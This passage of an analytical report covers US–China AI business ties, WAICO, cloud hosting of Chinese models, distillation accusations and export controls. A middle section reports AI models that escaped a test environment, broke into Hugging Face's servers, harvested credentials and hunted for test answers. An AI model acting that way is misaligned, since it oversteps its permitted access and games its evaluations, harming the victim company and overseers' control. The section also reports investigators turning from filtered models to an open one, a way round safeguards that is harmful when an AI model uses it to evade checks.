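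Supporters of export controls can cite that gap as evidence that the controls work, while critics can cite the exhibition hall as a sign that the controls seem to have created a protected market for Nvidia's future competitors. Graylin thinks both sides are partly right, and that the controls impose real costs but tightening them further would achieve less. American companies with stands at WAIC are advertising at an event whose hosts hope to need American suppliers less each year.

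### Wuzhen and the China branches of American companies

American companies are easier to find at the Wuzhen Summit in Zhejiang province. China's internet regulator and the provincial government started the summit in 2014. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body that describes itself as an international organisation, has organised it since 2022.

Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibited at the summit's technology fair in November 2026, according to a Global Times article on People's Daily Online, both state media outlets. Intel showed workstations and PCs for running AI agents, and told Global Times it was working with Chinese partners on tasks such as spotting defects in factories. The organisers gave awards to an Intel processor, an AMD processor and Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft productivity tool.

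The article attributes the last two products to "AMD China" and "Microsoft China", and it quotes the chairman of Qualcomm China from a different event in October. Such branches employ local staff, sell to local customers and need good relations with local officials. They can show products and sign up partners, but headquarters in the United States decides which frontier models to build and how to test them for dangerous abilities. Baidu's speakers at Half Moon Bay were in a similar position.

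State media have a reason to blur this distinction, because a Microsoft stand makes it look as if American business rejects its government's restrictions. In fact, it shows that Microsoft's Chinese business still wants customers. The exhibitors at Wuzhen also make chips and office software, which are easier to sell in China than access to a frontier model. The deals that companies publicised around the summit are a better measure of that trade than the size of the stands.

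### Silicon Valley's Chinese networks

No event of comparable size brings Chinese companies to California. Contact there depends more on people who already live in the area. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) cites a 2020 study by the Paulson Institute, which promotes constructive ties between the two countries. The study estimated that Chinese researchers made up nearly a third of the world's top AI talent and that most of them worked for American companies and universities. A researcher at an American laboratory may have shared a dormitory in Beijing with someone who now works at DeepSeek or Moonshot, and the two can stay in touch without a conference.

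Journalists now write about the area's young Chinese technologists. The technology news site Rest of World published Viola Zhou's article *The Chinese whiz kids of Silicon Valley* on 11 May 2026, according to a digest from the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford.

The Berkeley China Summit, a student-run event at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the more formal meeting places. Its *2026 AI Summit* invites leaders in "AI research, industry, entrepreneurship, and investment", a group similar to the guest list at Half Moon Bay. The announcement promises only a discussion of technologies and products, which is a more realistic aim for a student group than the working groups and influence on government policy that the Half Moon Bay hosts advertised in 2018.

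Open-source software gives engineers another reason to meet. The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, looks after PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks that developers in both countries use. Its head of AI technology, Matt White, has hosted Chinese researchers and founders at the annual PyTorch Conference. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) recounts his visits to laboratories, start-ups and investors in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in April 2026. White wants Chinese developers to contribute to his foundation's projects, so he is not neutral about such visits. But the arrangement resembles MLPerf, the speed test that kept its Chinese members, because the participants share work and publish the results.

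These networks are probably the most direct remaining contact between people who build models in the two countries. They are also the hardest to study. An engineer at a dinner speaks only for themselves, has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and leaves no record of the conversation. Without a record, people who fear leaks and people who hope for mutual understanding can both assume the conversation went as they expected.

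### WAICO, a rival to the UN or a complement to it

The main diplomatic result of WAIC is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier proposed there in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in the city, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Because it is a treaty organisation of states, companies such as Alibaba and Google cannot join.

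MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Neither the United States nor any other major Western democracy is a member. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 countries as part of the "Global South", a loose term for developing countries that does not usually cover Russia, Belarus or Serbia. The membership has since grown, with Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

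Some analysts see WAICO as a rival to existing institutions. In this view, as Graylin describes it, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the United Nations can agree on anything binding. Writing for DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China calls WAICO "a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies" and also sees it as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI products. At least one Chinese company seems to hope for something similar. Peng and colleagues report that Tony Li, who runs Keenon Robotics, said at WAIC that China should turn its early lead into a leading role in global standard-setting, and that he wanted a safety assessment scheme for humanoid robots under WAICO.

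The other reading is that WAICO complements the UN's work. Its early plans focus on "capacity building", meaning the training, computing power and data that a country needs to use AI. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and has proposed a global fund for the same purposes. Many governments say they want this help. In views sent in before the UN's own AI meeting that month, governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

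Graylin concludes that the first reading is right about China's intentions and the second about what WAICO would do. Both readings can also be true of the same training course. An official who learns to build public services with a free Chinese model gains a useful skill and is more likely to choose Chinese suppliers afterwards. American companies do much the same when they give software to universities.

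How much this matters depends on what WAICO does next, and Thome found in August that little was known about its plans. American companies lose little apart from some sales if it pays for courses and uses tests that other international bodies also accept. But if it writes its own technical rules and members adopt them, a company that wants to sell in Jakarta or Brasília may have to meet requirements it had no part in drafting. Graylin therefore recommends that the United States seek observer status. Schaefer doubts that WAICO will get that far because China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have had little success. She wants to see a broader range of countries sign up first.

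### The G7 and the UN in the summer of 2026

American AI executives gained access to heads of government elsewhere while WAIC was losing its American guests. In June, France invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, the French company Mistral AI and several start-ups to the Évian summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the invitation unprecedented. The executives discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with the G7 leaders at a working lunch.

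None of the large companies on that list is Chinese. This is unsurprising because China is not a G7 member, though France did bring in five other non-members: India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. Brazil signed the WAICO agreement a month later, which suggests that governments outside the two blocs see no need to choose between them.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 member states. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could also take part, so the meeting was open to both industries, unlike the G7. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption.

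The AI for Good summit, run by the UN's telecommunications agency, followed in the same city. A new commission of about 44 members first met there on 8 July. Its members include the presidents or prime ministers of countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore, as well as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which companies can agree on without giving up any competitive advantage.

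At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for testing AI models. Geneva thus had both American executives and a Chinese state institute on its programme, unlike Évian or the main stage in Shanghai that summer, although the executives and the institute were there to discuss different things.

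## What business do US and Chinese AI companies still do with each other?

American companies sell access to Chinese AI models, license Chinese patents and sometimes use Chinese models in their own work. Much of this requires no contact between the companies, because the Chinese developers have already published their models. Publishing them also makes the Chinese developers cheap competitors to the American labs, which accuse several of them of copying.

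### Chinese models on American clouds

To host an open-weight model, a cloud company copies the weights onto its own servers and charges customers for the text that goes in and comes out. For example, Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, runs Z.ai's GLM-5 in a data centre in Virginia. The Chinese developer does not run the model, so it does not see what customers type, but the model could still contain hidden flaws.

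Amazon offers Chinese AI models through Bedrock, its cloud service for renting AI models. In February 2026, its cloud business, AWS, added six open-weight models to Bedrock, all from Chinese developers: two from Z.ai and one each from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba. In *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), AWS advertised "significantly lower inference costs", meaning the costs of running trained models. Newer models from Z.ai and MiniMax followed five weeks later, according to AWS's *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

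Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and the model was available on Amazon Bedrock by October. The state newspaper Global Times reported this based on information from Z.ai, and AWS's documentation page *Z.AI* also lists the model. The financial terms are less certain. 每经网's *智谱GLM-5.3上架Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a Chinese business news item that credits another Chinese outlet, says AWS shares revenue with Z.ai based on how much customers use the model. 钛媒体's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道* adds that Z.ai has similar arrangements with several other foreign clouds and with Alibaba's cloud in China. Neither article gives the percentage, and AWS's documentation does not mention a payment.

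If those accounts are right, Amazon pays a Chinese company when customers use GLM-5.3 on Bedrock, which makes this a clearer case of trade than DeepSeek's R1 on Microsoft's Azure. The ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies does not stop Microsoft from selling R1 to private customers.

Smaller American companies also distribute these models. Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, offers GLM-5.3 through a service that connects to many models, according to its *GLM 5.3 now available on AI Gateway*. Developers who already use the service can switch from an American model to a Chinese one with a small code change.

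### The Qualcomm–Huawei patent agreement

Huawei and Qualcomm announced a multi-year patent agreement on 5 October 2026 (Huawei, 2026). It includes cross-licences, which let each company use the other's patented inventions in 5G, computing, AI and networking without being sued. Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's US patents if regulators approve the deal. The press release, reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei and Qualcomm Announce Broad Patent License Agreement* (2026), does not include a price.

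It also does not show which company pays more. Alan Fan, Huawei's head of intellectual property, said that the agreement demonstrated the value of Huawei's innovations. John Han, who runs Qualcomm's licensing business, said that it reaffirmed Qualcomm's leadership in 5G. Both companies will negotiate with other licensees, so they have a reason to present the deal as evidence of their own patents' value.

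US and Chinese companies have kept making patent deals even when relations between their countries were worse than they are now. In 2020 Huawei agreed to pay Qualcomm $1.8 billion to catch up on licence fees, even though US rules barred it from buying Qualcomm's chips, according to ITPro's *Qualcomm and Huawei end licensing spat*. In August 2026 Huawei signed a cross-licence with the American computer maker HP that includes some of Huawei's Wi-Fi patents, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei and HP sign global Wi-Fi patent cross-licensing agreement* (2026).

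Patent licences survive partly because patents are already public. A licence gives permission to use an invention that any engineer can read about, whereas a chip sale gives the buyer something it may be unable to make. Companies also sign cross-licences to avoid suing each other, and their engineers may never meet. People's Daily Online presents the agreement between Huawei and Qualcomm as an opening for cooperation, which is fair if cooperation includes paying for patents, but the agreement is weak evidence that the two companies will develop AI together.

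### Do American developers build with Chinese models?

Steve Hoffman, who runs the start-up incubator Founders Space, told the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that some companies he has seen use Chinese open models to keep more control over their data (*China-U.S. innovation cooperation creates shared opportunities*, 2026). He didn't name a company. His explanation makes sense, but it doesn't show how many American start-ups do this.

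In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that a team at Meta, one of the main American AI developers, had used Alibaba's Qwen and other models to train a system code-named Avocado. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the work, and People's Daily Online's account of it includes no confirmation from Meta. If the report is true, this would be a closer technical link than hosting, though Meta could have used Qwen without talking to Alibaba.

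Graylin and colleagues mention an even weaker claim, an allegation that Apple uses Qwen in Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers. Earlier public reporting partly supports this for devices sold in China, but the current extent of Qwen's use is unconfirmed. A Chinese model in Apple's Chinese products would be little evidence of American demand, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell there.

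### How Hugging Face used a Chinese model against an American one

The clearest case of an American company relying on a Chinese model began with a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of AI models and datasets. The company found the intruder in its internal systems in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an AI agent. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected login credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend.

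Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and searched for the answers to the tests OpenAI was giving them, according to Sherman (2026) in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*.

To work out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent it to commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", Fortune (2026) reported. The team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers.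 The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

Sherman uses the case to argue against a general ban on Chinese models. He accepts that they could contain backdoors (hidden flaws that an attacker can exploit later) and that they undercut American developers. But a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had just failed it. He thinks policymakers should test how useful and risky individual models are rather than sort them by country.

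The incident supports this argument only up to a point. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves. An American open-weight model would also work if it were good enough, and so might a hosted model whose provider made an exception for known security teams. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. There is good reason for such measures, because a model that will analyse attack code for an investigator may do the same for a criminal.

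Z.ai apparently had no part in the response. Hugging Face downloaded the model as anyone else could, so the episode shows that open weights can be useful to a company in another country even when it does not work with the developer.

### How close are the two sides on performance and price?

The leading US model was 2.7 per cent ahead of its Chinese rivals in March 2026, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited by People's Daily Online. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess. The best models scored around 1,500 at the time, so the gap was about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the US model in about 56 of 100 comparisons.

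That is a small lead, but it measures which answers people like, not which model is better at a long engineering job or a dangerous task such as hacking. The comparison also predates newer releases on both sides, including GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The difference in price is much larger. In September 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million tokens of output from its V4 Pro model (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, about five times as much. People's Daily Online took both figures from the companies' price lists. Comparing these two models favors DeepSeek, because American companies also sell cheaper ones, such as the small models GPT-5.4 mini and nano, which OpenAI introduced in March.

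The cost of finishing a job also depends on more than the list price. A cheaper model loses much of its price advantage if it writes three times as much text to solve a problem, and mistakes cost money to fix. Vercel points out that GLM-5.3 uses fewer output tokens than its predecessor at the same effort setting, which lowers the bill even if the price per token stays the same. Still, a business with millions of simple requests has an obvious reason to try the cheaper model.

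### Cooperating and undercutting at once

If an American company that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock moves its routine work to GLM-5.3 on the same service, Amazon keeps the customer, Z.ai earns its reported share, and Anthropic loses the sale. Because Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, it can gain from Anthropic's success while helping a Chinese competitor take some of Anthropic's business.

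Open weights expose the Chinese developer to price competition too. If the licence allows it, any cloud company can host the model and charge less than the developer does. This probably explains why Z.ai wants revenue-sharing agreements, since downloads alone bring in no money.

At WAIC in July, Graylin found that Chinese labs earn little from text models at home and that foreign demand has become their "growth engine". The labs' heads told him they publish their weights mainly for commercial reasons and that the government had not pressed them to stop. If he is right, American restrictions on hosting could hurt Chinese developers' revenue more than their small share of the American market suggests.

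DeepSeek may be under less pressure to make money. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned, without a conventional business model, and valued partly on the expectation that the state will support it. American developers have a fair complaint if they compete with a company that does not need to cover its costs. But low prices alone do not prove a subsidy, because DeepSeek could be running its models efficiently or accepting a lower profit.

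American users also depend on China continuing to allow these releases. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Companies that have already downloaded the weights could keep using them but might not get the next version.

### The dispute over distillation

American developers say some of this competition comes from copying. Distillation is a normal way to make a smaller, cheaper model from a larger one's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from the "adversarial" kind, which often breaks the original developer's terms of use. By that definition, Meta's reported use of Qwen would be authorised if Qwen's licence allowed it.

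A developer copying a stronger model without authorisation may, for example, send it thousands of hard mathematics problems, ask for its reasoning as well as its answers, and train another model on the results. The developer may also ask the stronger model to correct the other model's work and explain its corrections. Teachers, programmers and researchers make similar requests every day, so the practice is hard to detect from a single conversation.

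In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Maldonado in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account, according to Rowe (2026) in *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*.

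In June Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. In September the US National Security Agency and other agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, and by October Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

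Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government and sympathetic commentators. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article on the June accusation, noted that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by the time of publication. It quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder".

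China's commerce ministry made a similar case in September. It called the American claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to another Global Times article, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In July, Beijing had already accused American firms of training their models on Chinese ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

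The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, but that does not answer the complaint that the companies used fraudulent accounts to get the outputs. Whether such copying amounts to theft is a separate legal question, and the Institute for Law & AI criticises participants in the debate for often assuming the answer.

### How strong is the evidence?

Only Anthropic and OpenAI can see their own account records, which might show that a group of accounts behaved suspiciously and who controlled them. Proving that a company trained a particular model on the answers those accounts received would also require knowing what was in the model's training data. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse and have asked Washington for help, so their figures deserve an independent check.

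Researchers asked for that kind of evidence in July, after American claims of "IP theft" against Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they found evidence lacking, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which is owned by Alibaba, a company Anthropic had accused the month before.

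*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) examines academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 in which Chinese researchers describe how they distilled leading models, including by adversarial methods. These papers make it hard to dismiss the practice as an American fabrication. But a paper by one research group doesn't prove an accusation against another company, and EconoTimes notes that the September disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

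One can reasonably believe that unauthorised distillation happens on a large scale and still doubt that it explains why Chinese models are so close behind, since Chinese labs also have skilled researchers and their own methods.

### Is the Frontier Model Forum an alliance against Chinese developers?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety and security of frontier AI. Amazon and Meta have since joined, but it has no Chinese members. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* explains that the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards, as well as threats and dangerous capabilities. For example, a company that finds a new way to make a model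 give weapons advice can warn the others.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Sharing signs of suspicious activity could help because a copier blocked by one company may move to another, which can then spot it sooner.

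In June, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, made the safety case for this work in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). He argued that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals could then use those abilities in cyberattacks on the United States, and if the copier published its model, criminals anywhere could use it too. This is plausible because, in the Hugging Face case, the team turned to GLM-5.2 for work that guarded models refused to do.

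But the companies also have money at stake. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Protecting that revenue is a legitimate business aim, but it differs from preventing a disaster, and a body that does both will struggle to convince Chinese companies that its concern is safety.

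The Forum tries to keep some distance from trade policy. Its February 2026 brief on distillation names no country, and it has a policy against lobbying. Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific measures, but he also said that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail without action on distillation, which is close to a policy recommendation. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law, since rivals who agree among themselves which customers to refuse may be breaking it.

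The best argument against calling the Forum an anti-Chinese alliance is that its members do business with China. Amazon sells models from at least three of the companies Anthropic has accused: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Microsoft reportedly sells DeepSeek's R1, and Meta reportedly trained a model with help from Qwen. Three of the six members do seem to have formed a common defence against distillation by rivals, most of them Chinese. An agreement among all six to stop hosting Chinese models would be much stronger evidence of an alliance, but Amazon has added more of them in 2026.

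## What do the two governments forbid?

Amazon can sell access to GLM-5.3 because no US law stops a private company from hosting a Chinese model for private customers. Many other dealings between the two industries need a government's permission, and the rules differ for goods, services, money, knowledge and people crossing the border. Washington imposed most of the early restrictions. Beijing has since added its own, and in 2026 it held up Nvidia's licensed chip sales and Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus.

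### Chips, and the data centres that rent them out

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. For the best chips, the bureau applied a "presumption of denial", meaning it would usually refuse the licence.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. A chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance" is below 21,000. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about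 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip named in the rule, scores about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

The exporter must also show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips and that its total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. An independent American laboratory tests samples before export. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

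These conditions apply only to chips going to China itself. The presumption of denial remains if a Chinese company wants the same H200 for a data centre in Malaysia, so on paper it became easier to license the chip for use in China than for a Chinese company's use in Malaysia.

Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in total, but few arrived at first. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report. Their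 combined total was less than 3 per cent of the 750,000 chips allowed.

Much of the delay came from the Chinese side. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China approves each import individually and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. He puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, not 75,000. Beijing wants its own chip makers to have customers, and in 2025 it had already barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips.

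Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, wrote in September that Chinese customs was still blocking the H200s. This conflicts with the August report and with what Nvidia later told investors. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China but had since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, adds that all the sales came in the latest quarter and that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter excludes Chinese data centres. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, roughly a tenth of what Washington had approved. The chips had US approval, so a refused licence does not explain why shipments stopped.

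Washington relaxed controls on direct chip sales but tightened those on indirect access. A Chinese developer that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in another country, and Chinese companies have trained many of their best models this way. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located. Data centres with non-Chinese owners could still buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

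The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

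Recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users of apps and online shops, are exempt. This exemption could be hard to police, because the chips that rank videos for ByteDance can also train a language model.

The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the day Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Trump often takes such action before their meetings. It also gives a domestic reason: earlier reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling and failed to control access to foreign data centres. The department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says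 the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

A Chinese spokesman called the measure "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying one country's law to what people do in another. The description is fair to an extent, because the rule requires a Malaysian company to get permission before serving certain customers. Washington responds that controls on shipping chips achieve little if anyone can rent the chips.

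### Access to models

The US ban on DeepSeek is narrow. A Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July 2026 but published on 20 October, requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order does not cover the agencies' national security systems, and an agency can ask for an exception. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that private and personal use remain legal.

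The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". A software company that built a feature on DeepSeek's open weights can therefore lose a government customer even if it has never dealt with DeepSeek. Agencies may struggle to find such products because suppliers do not always say which model they use. Some suppliers may drop DeepSeek altogether to avoid maintaining a separate version for the government.

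Washington has also restricted access to American models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone, including Americans, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), another Reuters report. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in July only some trusted US organisations could use Mythos.

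Beijing is considering similar restrictions. The Straits Times, citing three unnamed people, reports that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others in June and July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Two of the three said the talks covered both open and closed models. Officials also raised the idea of making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

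A Chinese court journal summarised a meeting in May at which legal experts proposed three levels of control for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay in China or remain unpublished. These proposals were not government policy.

### Investment and the Manus case

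American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, some of which would now be illegal. Since January 2025 a US Treasury rule has banned Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. The rule also bans them from financing a company developing a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computational operations, and requires them to notify the Treasury if the figure is above 10<sup>23</sup>. Purchases of publicly traded shares are generally exempt.

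Training DeepSeek's V3, the base for its R1 model, took an estimated 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a third of the level at which the ban starts but well above the level for notification. This common method of estimation multiplies the parameters the model uses for each token (37 billion) by the number of training tokens (14.8 trillion), and then by six. Larger models since then have probably crossed the upper limit, so the ban covers more investment each year even though the threshold is fixed.

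*China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (Park, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing plans to require companies such as Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to get government approval before they accept American capital. An American investor might then need to comply with both governments' rules.

The Manus case shows that Beijing will act against a deal even after the sale. Meta bought Manus, an AI agent company started by Chinese founders, for $2 billion. Chinese regulators reviewed whether the sale broke investment rules and by March 2026 had reportedly barred two Manus executives from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By late May the founders were reportedly considering raising about $1 billion from outside investors to buy the company back,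 according to Park.

Undoing the purchase of a software company is harder than returning a factory, because Meta's engineers may already have seen the code and worked with the staff. The order may mainly affect other founders, who can no longer assume that moving a company out of China will let them sell it to an American buyer. Chinese authorities have investigated other AI start-ups that moved abroad for possible export control violations, and in June they tightened the rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology or data.

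### When a conversation counts as an export

Under the Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules, a company can export controlled technology or source code by releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. Showing someone a design or explaining it aloud can count. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa learns in a Santa Clara office how to make a restricted chip, the company has exported that knowledge to China. The rule does not apply to permanent US residents.

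Most conversations about AI do not come close to breaking these rules. The rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a particular product, so an opinion about AI policy does not qualify. Sharing information that does qualify usually requires a licence only if the government's control list restricts it for the country in question. The list includes manufacturing details for an advanced chip but not most ordinary software know-how.

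The restrictions also depend on who receives the information. For many organisations on the Entity List, the licence requirement covers everything under the regulations, including ordinary know-how that could go to another Chinese company without a licence. The bureau added Z.ai to the list in January 2025. The listing does not stop Amazon from hosting Z.ai's models, because it restricts what Americans send to Z.ai, not what they receive from it. But an Amazon engineer who privately sent Z.ai unpublished advice on making GLM-5.3 run faster might well need a licence.

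The regulations don't cover published information. Technology counts as published once anyone can get it and pass it on, for example from a website, a library or a talk at an open conference. Sending a manuscript to a journal or conference for publication is also allowed. A separate exemption covers fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists normally publish and for which the researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A Google researcher can therefore present a paper to an audience that includes Huawei staff. But if the researcher describes an unpublished training method to them over dinner afterwards, neither exemption is likely to apply.

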